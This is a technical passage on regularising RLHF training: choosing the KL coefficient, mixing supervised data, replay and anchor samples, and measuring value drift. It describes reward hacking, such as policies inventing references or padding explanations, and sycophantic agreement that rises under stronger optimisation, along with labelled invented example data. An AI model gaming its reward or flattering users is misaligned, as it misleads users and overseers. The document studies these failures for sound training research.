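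Mukobi and colleagues varied the KL coefficient β of the PPO baseline that they compared with SuperHF, keeping all other settings fixed. At the end of each run, they averaged the reward over 400 responses, using a reward model that had not guided the training. The average rose from −2.86 at β = 0 to −2.77 at 0.1 and −1.85 at 0.2, then fell to −2.13 at 0.4. In theory, a lower β always permits a higher reward, so the runs at low β must have fallen well short of their optimum, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. They had also tuned the other settings for the run at 0.2, which may have favoured it.

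Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2023), in *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation*, found that β could be too low or too high. They trained FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, to decide whether an argument supports a belief and to explain the decision as a chain of linked concepts. At β = 0.3, the share of semantically correct explanations rose from 35% after SFT to 48%. At 0.1, the policy earned more reward by padding its explanations with repeated links, and near 1.0 it was almost identical to the SFT model. As β rose past 0.3, the explanations got worse while decision accuracy stayed at its highest level, so the coefficients that worked well differed even between two parts of the same task.

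*ODIN* (2024) studied reward models that favour long answers. Raising β kept answers shorter but also brought the policy back towards the SFT model and lowered its score against that model. When the researchers clipped rewards at a fixed maximum, β made little difference. The formula explains this fairly well. If clipping cuts an exploit's reward advantage from 1 point to 0.2, an exploit with a reference probability of one in a thousand reaches 50% at β = 0.029 instead of 0.145, so most coefficients that a developer would try are already high enough to keep it below 50%. A drawback of clipping is that it gives excellent and merely good responses the same reward.

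Recent sweeps mostly favour lower values of β. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of responses and a reward model picks the better one. The sweep used 40,000 training prompts and β values of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. The peak true reward, expressed as a chess-style Elo rating, rose from 357 at the highest β to 1,122 at the lowest, though the rise was not perfectly steady. Because the lowest value did best, the sweep did not show where exploitation begins to outweigh improvement.

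In the mathematics runs by Shah and colleagues, lower coefficients also gave higher accuracy with both of the stable combinations. By contrast, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried three values and got the best results on all three of its benchmarks with the middle one, 0.03. That study changed the strength of an exploration bonus together with β, so the penalty may not fully explain the result. In a sweep on summarisation with the small model Pythia 1B, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a higher β kept the policy close to the reference but reduced exploration. A method that suppressed only the updates where the reward model was unreliable reached a higher true reward than any coefficient in the sweep.

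A developer cannot copy a coefficient from any of these studies, because they differ in reward scale, algorithm and penalty placement. They also measure reward, accuracy or win rate rather than whether the model keeps the authored behaviour.

Developers also can't safely assume that behaviour changes steadily between two coefficients they have tried. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that stronger optimisation can first reduce agreement with a user's false belief and then increase it. Suppose a user insists that the church dates from 1342, and the SFT model agrees half of the time. Corrections earn 0.5 points. Agreement usually earns nothing, but one agreeing answer in a hundred is charming enough to earn a full point. Under the intended penalty, the best policy agrees in 28% of its answers at β = 0.5, 17% at 0.2, 60% at 0.1 and over 99% at 0.05. A developer who stopped at 0.2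 would wrongly conclude that reward training fixes the problem.

### Why training on checkable answers drops the penalty

Much current training omits the KL penalty. According to Lambert, developers of reasoning models dropped it to speed up learning, and the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, do not include it. He and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe for TMax, a model that works in a computer terminal, but lowered the reward, so they set β to 0 in the final recipe.

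The main justification is that a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs a test on code is much harder to exploit than a reward model. The developer also wants the policy to move a long way, towards solutions that the SFT model seldom finds. In this setting the penalty mostly holds back improvement, as the scores at β = 0.5 suggest.

Developers of agents have had more trouble with a different kind of drift, between the copies of the policy that generate responses and the copy that learns. In large systems, the generating copies run several updates behind, and small numerical differences between the generation and training programs add up over long tasks. Newer methods therefore limit the policy's distance from the copy that produced the data, called the sampler. Zhang goes furthest by making the sampler the reference for the KL term, which removes the need for a separate reference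 model. This keeps learning stable but doesn't keep the policy close to the demonstrated behavior, because the sampler moves along with the policy. A penalty towards the original model can also help stability. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an arithmetic game with generation up to 20 updates behind. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss at β = 0.005 stayed stable.

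The penalty is still useful when the aim is to preserve authored values. No program can check whether a paragraph about conflicting records expresses the right amount of doubt, so the developer has to rely on a reward model shaped by people's preferences. Even a perfect reward would score many acceptable answers equally, and only the penalty keeps the model giving them in the proportions it learned from the demonstrations. In mathematics, few people care which of two correct proofs a model gives, but when an author has chosen how it should decline a request or express doubt, teaching that choice of wording is much of the purpose of the demonstrations.

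One serious argument against needing the penalty is that reinforcement learning stays fairly close to its starting point without it, because it learns from the policy's own responses. Lambert reports that Shenfeld and colleagues found that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those closest to the original model. They also found that a model's KL divergence on the new task closely tracked how much it forgot of its earlier abilities, with an R² of 0.96. Staying close should help preserve behaviour that the reward does not affect. But if the reward favours confident answers, every policy that earns a high reward will have lost the hedges, including the one closest to the original model.

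### Approximating other coefficients without retraining

Training a separate policy for each coefficient is expensive. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to approximate other coefficients with a single trained policy. It follows directly from the formula for the best policy. If training with coefficient β gives π_β, proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), then

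π_ref^(1−λ) · π_β^λ is proportional to π_ref · exp(λ · r/β),

which is the best policy for the coefficient β/λ. The reward model is no longer needed, because the trained policy already contains its effect. Setting λ to 0 gives the SFT model, 1 gives the trained policy, and 0.5 gives the policy for twice the original coefficient. Values above 1 extrapolate to weaker penalties.

In the church example, 2.6% of answers are still hedged after training at β = 0.2. Blending that policy with the SFT model at λ = 0.5 gives hedged answers a weight of √(0.8 · 0.026) and confident ones a weight of √(0.2 · 0.974). Rescaling these weights to add up to 1 gives 25% and 75%, the same shares the formula gives for β = 0.4.

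For real responses the method is only approximate, because a language model cannot blend the probabilities of whole responses. Instead, the method blends the two models' scores for each next token, rescales them and samples. This ignores what happens later in the response. Suppose both models produce each of two openings half the time. After the first opening they continue identically, but after the second the SFT model hedges 99% of the time and the trained policy 1%. Blending whole responses at λ = 0.5 would produce the second opening 17% of the time, but blending token by token produces it 50% of the time. The approximation is therefore least reliable where training has changed behaviour most. Running both models for every token also roughly doubles the computation needed to generate text.

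The derivation also assumes that training reached its optimum under the intended penalty. In practice, a blend traces a path between the SFT model and whatever policy the run produced. It can't reveal an exploit that the run never sampled, even at λ = 2. It is best to train at the low end of the range, where exploits are most likely to appear, and blend back towards the SFT model. The blends show roughly where the hedges disappear, so the developer can then train two or three policies properly in that region.

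### A procedure for choosing β

The developer first sets the reward scale by sampling perhaps 16 responses from the SFT model to each of several hundred prompts, measuring the standard deviation of the reward within each prompt, and dividing all rewards by the typical standard deviation. The divisor should stay constant throughout training and across all runs so that β has the same meaning in each run. The developer can then use the bell-curve approximation to choose which values of β to try. It puts the best policy's divergence at about 0.06 nats for β = 3 and 50 nats for β = 0.1.

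The grid should be logarithmic, with each coefficient about a third of the one before, because tenfold steps can skip the narrow range in which an exploit becomes dominant. The developer should use the same demonstrations, reward model, prompts and number of updates for every run, and save checkpoints during each. An early checkpoint at a low β can match the reward of the final policy at a higher β, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found, but it may not keep the same authored behaviour.

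Each run needs at least two scores that do not come from the training reward. To estimate the true reward, experts who can check the facts compare the policy's answers with the SFT model's, without knowing which is which. To measure retention, they count how often the policy expresses the degree of confidence the demonstration writers would have wanted. They should do this on both familiar and new kinds of question. The developer should decide how much retention the policy may lose before seeing any results.

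Scores pooled across prompts can mislead. Li and colleagues show that the pooled share of wrong answers among accepted ones can change with β even if it stays constant on every prompt. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of answers to an easy question, of which 1% are wrong, and 10% of answers to a hard question, of which 30% are wrong. The pooled share of wrong answers is 3.9%. As β falls, the checker accepts nearly all answers to both questions, and the pooled share rises to 15.5% only because the hard question now contributes as many accepted answers as the easy one. Comparing runs prompt by prompt avoids this problem.

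The table shows an invented example for the model that answers questions about churches, drug doses and elections. Each percentage is based on 400 test prompts. The developer requires the model to answer at least 85% of familiar prompts with appropriate confidence.

| β (invented data) | KL from SFT model (nats) | Proxy reward gained | Experts prefer it to the SFT model | Appropriate confidence, familiar prompts | Appropriate confidence, new prompts |
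|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 | 0 | – | 90% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 54% | 90% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 61% | 88% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 2.6 | 63% | 79% | 71% |
| 0.03 | 18 | 3.5 | 55% | 52% | 49% |
| 0.01 | 30 | 4.1 | 41% | 30% | 28% |

A coefficient of 0.01 gives the highest proxy reward but the worst policy in the table. Expert preference is highest at 0.1, but the lead over 0.3 is only two points, and each figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The nine-point difference in confidence on familiar prompts is too large to be chance at this sample size. The developer therefore chooses 0.3, repeats that run with two more random seeds, and perhaps tries 0.17 to see whether expert preference can rise further before retention falls below the limit.

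In these invented figures, lowering β to 0.1 reduces control but improves robustness. The model's confidence matches the demonstrations less often on familiar prompts and becomes more appropriate on new ones. Below 0.1, both get worse because the reward model's errors dominate. A real grid might show no such trade-off. If retention falls below the limit before expert preference has risen at any coefficient, the reward favours unintended behaviour, and a finer grid will not help. The developer then has to correct the reward model, add demonstrations, or use the demonstrations directly in the later training.

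## Mixing supervised data into the reinforcement learning updates

A developer can use the demonstrations directly during reinforcement learning by adding an SFT loss to the objective. Each update then combines the policy's own responses, scored by the reward model, with responses that people wrote or selected. The added loss protects demonstrated behaviour that the SFT model shows only occasionally, which the KL penalty barely protects.

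### What the penalty leaves unprotected

The penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, so a response that the policy no longer produces adds nothing to it. In the church example, 5% of the SFT model's answers explain why the records conflict. If the policy stops giving that explanation and changes nothing else, its KL divergence from the SFT model is log(1/0.95), or 0.051 nats. At β = 0.1, that lowers the objective by about 0.005 points of reward.

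An SFT loss averages over the data instead. If the demonstrated responses follow a distribution D, the loss is the average of −log π(y) over D, and as Lambert derives, it equals KL(D ‖ π) plus a constant that the policy cannot affect. Minimising it therefore minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, with the data first. If the data also contain explanations 5% of the time, a policy that cuts them to 0.01% has a divergence in this direction of

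0.05 · log(0.05/0.0001) + 0.95 · log(0.95/0.9999) = 0.311 − 0.049 ≈ 0.26 nats.

| Share of answers with an explanation | KL(policy ‖ SFT model), as in the penalty | KL(data ‖ policy), as in the SFT loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| 0.1% | 0.046 | 0.15 |
| 0.01% | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| 1 in a million | 0.051 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.051 | infinite |

The penalty levels off once the explanations are rare. The SFT loss keeps growing by about 0.115 nats for every further tenfold reduction.

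### The combined objective

With a weight γ on the supervised data, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) + γ · E_D[log π(y|x)].

Suppose users find the explanations tedious, so the reward model scores them half a point below ordinary answers. The table shows the share of explanations in the best policy at β = 0.1 for several values of γ. The last column gives the β that would preserve the same share without supervised data.

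| γ | Explanations left | Equivalent β with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035% | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3.5% | 1.3 |

A β of 1.3 would hold back every change on every prompt, including the improvements the developer wants from the reward. The SFT loss acts mainly on prompts like those in the data, so with both coefficients the developer can protect a particular behaviour without restricting everything else.

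However, the SFT loss is a poor substitute for the KL penalty in preventing exploits. For example, the invented archive reference earns an extra point and never appears in the demonstrations. With γ = 0.1 and no penalty, the best policy uses it in 90% of answers, because the loss only requires the policy to keep some probability on the demonstrated responses. With β = 0.1 and no supervised data, the best policy uses it in 96% of answers if the SFT model invents a reference once in a thousand answers. Using both terms lowers the share to 62%, which is still far too high.

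Putting the k3 estimate in the loss also reverses the direction of the KL divergence on average. But the estimate still comes from the policy's own samples, so once the policy has stopped producing explanations, no samples contain any for the penalty to reinforce. Supervised data continue to provide examples of explanations, however rarely the policy produces them.

### Pretraining text and hand-picked samples

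In the best-known use of this objective, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in random documents from GPT-3's pretraining data instead of demonstrations, because they found that PPO made their models worse at reading comprehension and translation. For each minibatch, the code computed the PPO gradient, then the pretraining gradient, and added the two, with β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. They used eight pretraining examples for every PPO episode, which doubled the training time. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models. The prompts for the first three tests include a few worked examples, and an automatic judge scored the last test.

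| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |

They also tried to reverse the drop in benchmark scores with a stronger KL penalty. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they set γ to 0, used the pretrained model as the reference and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts dropped sharply. On the same model, a γ of 20 or more restored both scores with a much smaller drop in reward.

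Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data themselves are essential. The penalty applied only to customers' prompts, so no value of β directly constrains what the policy does with a passage it never sees in training. But the pretraining mix changed both the direction of the divergence and the choice of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

The last row of the table shows a risk for anyone who wants to preserve authored content, which is that an SFT loss pulls the policy towards whatever its data contain. The mix restored reading comprehension but reversed some of the gain in truthfulness, and smaller models lost more. At 1.3 billion parameters, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 52% to 29%. This is roughly what one would expect, because internet text repeats many of the myths that TruthfulQA covers.

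The KL penalty was still necessary after pretraining data was added to the updates. People rated the models poorly at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model, describes a more selective version. During a reinforcement learning stage that covers many kinds of task at once, the developers add the same type of loss on hand-selected, high-quality samples to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the reinforcement learning tasks. These samples suit the needs of someone writing demonstrations better than random web text does, because a person has approved each one.

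### An SFT loss as a guard against the worst plausible reward

Supervised mixing also has a theoretical justification that has nothing to do with forgetting. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive an SFT loss from a game between the developer and an adversary who chooses the reward model. Many reward models fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well, and they can disagree wildly about responses that the comparisons do not include. For a given policy, the adversary picks the reward model r that minimises

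η · (E[r(y) − r(y₀)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r),

where y comes from the policy, y₀ comes from a fixed baseline, and L(r) is the reward model's usual loss on the comparisons. The baseline is there because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The adversary can freely lower the score of unfamiliar responses, but contradicting the comparisons raises L(r). The developer picks the policy that does best against this adversary.

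If it makes no difference who moves first, the developer can solve for the policy first. For any reward model, the best policy achieves an objective of β · log Z, and subtracting the baseline's reward leaves β · log Z − r(y₀). The rearrangement that DPO uses gives r(y₀) = β · log(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) + β · log Z, so log Z cancels:

β · log Z − r(y₀) = −β · log π(y₀) + β · log π_ref(y₀).

The last term does not depend on the policy, and the other is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. Rewriting L(r) in terms of the policy gives the DPO loss, so the game reduces to DPO plus ηβ times this SFT loss.

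The paper's three-response example can be applied to the church question. Suppose the data contain only one comparison, in which someone prefers a hedged answer to a bare "1342", and the third possible response cites an invented reference. DPO can reduce its loss to zero by giving "1342" no probability, even if the policy then invents references half the time. Adding an SFT loss on the hedged answer prevents this. Changing β would not, because in DPO it only changes how strongly each pair counts, while the SFT term changes the direction of the update.

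The guarantee limits how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below that of any policy whose responses are covered by the comparison data. This limit shrinks as 1/√N for N comparisons, even if the data contain little information about bad responses. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidate reward models and that all rewards lie between 0 and R. Swapping the order of moves also requires the set of candidates to be compact and to behave like a convex set, which holds for linear reward models but may not hold for a large network. The bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)². With R = 5, guaranteeing a shortfall below one point takes hundreds of millions of comparisons, so the theorem supports the form of the loss but provides very little information about any actual run.

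The theorem also assumes that each comparison is a noisy report of the true reward, and this assumption matters more for authored behaviour. If users systematically prefer crisp dates, the comparisons are biased, and an adversary constrained to fit them will not correct the bias. Liu and colleagues used the preferred responses from the comparison data as the baseline in their experiments. In the church example, that would mean applying the SFT loss to "1342". The theory also allows demonstrations as the baseline, if the comparisons include responses like them.

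The argument applies more directly to DPO than to PPO, because in PPO the developer trains the reward model beforehand and no adversary adjusts it to the policy.

The experiments gave modest gains. Liu and colleagues retrained two 7-billion-parameter chat models with η = 0.005 and all other settings the same as for plain DPO. GPT-4 preferred the version with the SFT loss over plain DPO in 56% and 54% of comparisons. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so the standard error is about 4 points and chance could explain either result. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the length-corrected score rose from 21.2 to 23.3 for one model and from 15.4 to 15.5 for the other. The clearest effect was on the probability of the preferred responses. Plain DPO steadily lowered it during training, and the SFT loss prevented much of the decline.

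### When demonstrations overwhelm the reward

Adding the SFT and reinforcement learning losses can easily give the demonstrations too much influence. Suppose the policy gives a demonstrated token probability p. Each time the demonstration appears in training, the SFT loss pushes up that token's logit with strength 1 − p. Reinforcement learning can reward the token only when the policy samples it, so if the token improves the reward by A, the average push is A · p · (1 − p). With p = 0.01 and A = 1, the supervised push is a hundred times stronger. In GRPO, the reward gradient also disappears whenever all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, while the supervised gradient remains.

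*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that most of the harm in ordinary SFT comes from "confident conflicts", where the model is nearly certain of one token and the demonstration contains another. Leaving these tokens out of the loss greatly reduced forgetting. The proposed method instead reduces their influence by weighting each token by the model's uncertainty at that point. Text sampled from the policy rarely contains such conflicts, which may be one reason reinforcement learning does less damage.

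When demonstrations are written to teach a behaviour, this remedy could stop the model from learning it as well as preventing the damage. For example, a pretrained model may assign almost all its probability to "1342" where the demonstration has "probably the 1340s". Such conflicts are safer to ignore during mixing than during the original SFT, since the SFT model should already have learned the demonstrated wording. If they become more common later in training, the reward is pushing the policy away from the demonstrations, and down-weighting them would hide the problem.

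Several methods from 2025 control the balance in other ways. CHORD multiplies the SFT loss by a coefficient that starts high and falls during training. A second version multiplies each token's loss by p · (1 − p), where p is the probability the policy gives the token. A token with 1% probability then has a weight of about 0.01 instead of 1, and tokens the policy has already learned also get little weight. SRFT applies both losses in every step and lowers the SFT weight when the policy's entropy is high.

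LUFFY places demonstrations in the same group as the policy's own responses and computes their advantages together, without a separate SFT loss. A plain reinforcement learning update would give a demonstrated token with p = 0.01 a gradient weight of 0.01, so LUFFY transforms the probability to p/(p + 0.1), which raises the weight to about 0.08. Prefix sampling gives the policy the beginning of a demonstration and lets it write the rest, so the reward applies to a partly demonstrated response. The prefixes get shorter during training.

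Researchers tested these methods mainly on reasoning, using demonstrations from stronger models and a program to check the answers. They wanted to teach the policy skills it lacked. A falling SFT weight suits that aim because the policy eventually surpasses the models that produced the demonstrations. A developer who wants to keep authored hedges starts with a policy that already has the behaviour and needs to stop it from drifting away. A falling weight would provide the least protection when the drift is greatest, so a constant weight is the more natural choice, although these experiments did not test it for that purpose.

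### What replay changes

Lambert reviews experiments in which SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is surprising if the SFT loss protects rare behaviour better than the penalty. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) explains most of this with a model that has only an old and a new behaviour. Let s be the policy's share of old behaviour. Suppose the two behaviours never overlap, the training data contain only the new one, and the policy already reproduces each one perfectly. The SFT loss is then log(1/(1 − s)) plus a constant. This is smallest at s = 0, so training eliminates the old behaviour even though the policy could represent it without error, because the SFT loss protects only behaviour that appears in the data.

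Replay means mixing examples of the old behaviour back into training. If they make up a share λ of the supervised data, the best policy has s = λ, so the developer decides how much of the old behaviour remains by choosing λ.

Replay has a different effect in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The optimal policy is already a fixed mixture in which old behaviour has share a, so training that reaches the optimum preserves that share. The practical danger is that the policy rarely samples the old behaviour. If it does so with probability s = 0.1%, a batch of 64 responses has a 94% chance of containing no example, which leaves the update with no data on that behaviour. With 5% replay (λ = 0.05), that chance drops to 3.5%. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan correct for the extra examples by weighting each response by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the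 mixture. This correction leaves the optimum unchanged and adds little noise, because the weights never exceed 1/(1 − λ), or 1.05 here.

The difference matters when the reward discourages the old behaviour. In the earlier example, where explanations score half a point too low, the optimum at β = 0.1 keeps only 0.035% of them. Weighted replay would help training settle at that level, while an SFT loss on the same examples would shift the optimum so that it keeps more of them.

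*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) objects that in comparisons of this form, SFT fits only new behaviour, while reinforcement learning aims at a mixture that includes the old. Part of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning comes from this difference in targets. The analysis is still useful for choosing data, but it is weak evidence that one training method is inherently safer.

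### Anchor samples in place of a penalty

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a form of replay on mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The model's score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, peaked at step 140 and then fell while the training reward kept rising. They resumed training from the step-140 checkpoint, using it as the reference model, at four values of β. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. The score did not decline at 1.0, but the model also stopped improving.

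Huang and colleagues then measured the KL divergence in both directions. Raising β sharply reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref), but KL(π_ref ‖ π) fell much more slowly, so the policy was still dropping solutions that the reference used. They attribute this to the direction of the penalty, which penalizes dropped behaviour only weakly. That explanation is incomplete, because their main runs put k3 in the loss, which on average does penalize dropped behaviour, and runs with k2 declined in the same way. A more likely cause is that k2 and k3 are both computed from the policy's own samples, which seldom include the behaviour it has dropped.

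ARMOR supplies the missing samples. For each problem, the reference model writes four responses, and the method adds one correct response, called an anchor, to the group that the policy wrote. This extra sampling raises the compute used for generation to about 125% of the original. Each anchor counts as an ordinary high-reward response, so its influence automatically shrinks as more responses in the group are correct, unlike the influence of an SFT loss. If 2 of 16 responses in the group are correct, a correct one gets an advantage of 2.6, and if 15 are correct, it gets 0.26.

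The method also changes the clipping rule, by mixing some of the reference's probability into both sides of the usual ratio of new to old probability:

[α · π + (1 − α) · π_ref] / [α · π_old + (1 − α) · π_ref].

Suppose a token's probability has fallen to 1% under the policy, while the reference gives it 50%. The usual limit lets one round of updates raise it to at most 1.28%. With α = 0.9375, the value used in these runs, the limit is 2.2%, so the policy can recover a dropped solution much faster.

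| Starting model and algorithm | Average mathematics score at the earlier peak | After ARMOR | Change on GPQA and MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6 | 45.8 | +4.2 and +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1 | 44.8 | −1.8 and −1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6 | 54.3 | +6.4 and +3.4 |

GPQA and MMLU-Pro test general knowledge and science. QAE gives most responses an advantage of zero, and the researchers suspect that it often discarded the anchors. Anchors alone stopped the decline but led to a lower peak, while the new clipping rule alone raised the peak but did not stop the decline. The researchers chose every checkpoint by its AIME24 score, which is also part of the average, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

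The method depends on reliably checking the reference responses it uses as anchors. When the researchers included incorrect ones, these earned negative advantages and drove the policy away from the reference. If the reward model favours confident answers, a hedged demonstration in a group of confident answers would also score below average, and the update would make hedging less likely even where it is the authored behaviour. For authored values, an SFT loss that ignores the reward is therefore the safer way to include demonstrations.

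### Choosing the data and the weight

The mixed data should concentrate on authored behaviour that the reward discourages or that the SFT model shows too rarely for the policy to sample. The policy moves towards the proportions in the data, so the set also needs examples of the opposite case, such as confident answers about churches whose records agree. Without them, the policy can learn to hedge too often. Ouyang and colleagues report that, given a question about a cannonball fired at a pumpkin, InstructGPT output that too many factors were involved to predict the result. They suspect that their labelers had rewarded humility too freely.

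The source of the examples also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* proves, in a simplified model, that SFT reinforces only the strategies in its demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that earns the reward. In its experiments, demonstrations by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. A developer can limit such forgetting by sampling several answers from the SFT model and having the demonstration writers select or edit the best ones. If general abilities decline, the developer can also mix in some pretraining text, preferably with its own weight, so that restoring the model's translation ability doesn't also make it repeat common myths again.

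Values of γ do not transfer between projects, because the right value depends on the scale of the reward and on whether the code averages the loss over tokens or over whole responses. The 27.8 used by Ouyang and colleagues and the 0.1 in the church example are therefore not comparable. The developer should fix β first, then try γ = 0 and a few values a factor of three apart, and take the smallest one that preserves the behaviour on held-out prompts. Logging the sizes of the reward gradient and the supervised gradient separately is also useful. If the supervised gradient is many times larger, the run is mostly another round of SFT, which can reset a model's opinions.

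When γ is too low, the policy assigns less and less probability to held-out demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues often saw the same decline on pretraining text when they used four pretraining examples per episode instead of eight. A developer can also save a few thousand responses from the SFT model before training and regularly compute their average log-probability under the policy. The drop from the starting value estimates KL(SFT model ‖ policy), which rises when the policy loses behaviours the SFT model had, and computing it requires no new text. If this estimate rises while the usual KL(policy ‖ SFT model) stays flat, the policy is narrowing.

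When γ is too high, the reward stops improving and the policy repeats phrases from the demonstrations in the wrong places, such as "the records conflict" in an answer about a drug dose. The probability of the mixed-in examples also keeps rising while that of held-out ones falls. This difference is not conclusive, because the SFT models of Ouyang and colleagues overfitted by this measure after one pass through the data, yet people still preferred the models trained for longer. Counting appropriate and inappropriate hedges on new prompts is a better test. If appropriate hedges become common only at values of γ that also stop the reward from rising, the reward model and the demonstrations reflect different standards for a good answer, and the developer has to correct one of them.

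## Where the model ends up on questions of value

Whether a council should demolish a church to build flats is a value task, because the answer expresses a moral or political choice and not only a fact. An expert can check whether records about the church contradict each other, which lets a developer count appropriate hedges, but no expert can settle whether the church should be demolished. Suppose the demonstrations set out both sides, while the reward model scores answers higher when they agree with the user. The developer then needs to know how often the final model takes a side, which side it takes, and whether a user's arguments can change its answer.

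### Scoring a stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed a model's opinions through training. They started with PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. They grouped the prompts by subject and kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics on which people disagree, such as abortion, immigration and climate action. The model answered each of the 550 questions five times at every checkpoint, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

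For each topic, the researchers averaged the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to the three labels across all the answers. A model's stance on immigration, for example, is therefore three shares that add up to 1. Drift is the change in each share over a stage of training. The label refers to the topic, not the wording of the question, so "yes, we should stop all immigration" counts as opposition to immigration.

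The labels are fairly reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label in 93% of 25,000 cases. But the neutral label covers refusals to discuss the church as well as careful accounts of both sides. A developer who wrote demonstrations of careful accounts would want to tell the two apart.

### What the demonstrations set

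Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions with answers by an older OpenAI model. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral responses about immigration by 38 points within the first 9% of training steps. Training it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

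These changes reflect the stances in the training data. Among the WildChat examples related to the 11 topics, 72% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Developers generally use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, and they teach it these opinions unintentionally.

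The researchers then trained the SFT models further on two standard sets of human and AI preferences, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05, DPO, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and stops widening the gap between answers once the preferred one leads by a fixed margin. They describe the resulting drifts as minimal, which is fair for abortion, where PPO on UltraFeedback raised support by 5 points, but less so for climate action, where PPO raised it by 20 points and SimPO by 27.

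Even so, most of these data did little to reward a change in stance, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. By the equal-reward rule, stances that earn the same reward should keep their relative proportions at any penalty strength β, so a stable stance here is not evidence of a strong penalty.

### Rewarding one side

For a harder test, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics. The supportive answer was always preferred in one condition, and the opposing answer in the other. The table shows the average drift over all 11 topics, measured as the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers with the rewarded stance.

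| SFT model, also the reference for PPO and DPO | PPO, opposition rewarded | DPO | SimPO | PPO, support rewarded | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, WildChat | +5 | +49 | +1 | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| Qwen 4B, WildChat | +1 | +23 | 0 | −2 | +44 | +15 |
| Llama 3B or Qwen 4B, Alpaca | +36 | +27 | +2 | +5 | +11 | +2 |

The label of the last row reflects an error in the paper, which prints the same 198 drift values for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, although the drift times differ. Values for two models from different families would not match to two decimal places on every topic and method, so one set is presumably a copy of the other.

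The most striking contrast is on abortion. When PPO rewarded opposition to abortion, opposition rose by 1 point in the Llama model trained on WildChat and by 35 points in the one trained on Alpaca. Because of the error, the 35-point figure may instead be for the Qwen model trained on Alpaca. The contrast holds either way, since opposition also rose by only 1 point in the Qwen model trained on WildChat, but the Alpaca result comes from only one model.

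Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small drifts to the KL penalty. The penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because PPO with the same coefficient of 0.05 moved the Alpaca model 36 points towards opposition, further than DPO did. SimPO has no penalty for leaving the SFT model, yet it moved the two WildChat models towards opposition by 1 point or less. DPO's large drifts are also hard to compare with PPO's, because the researchers used a learning rate 20 times as high for DPO.

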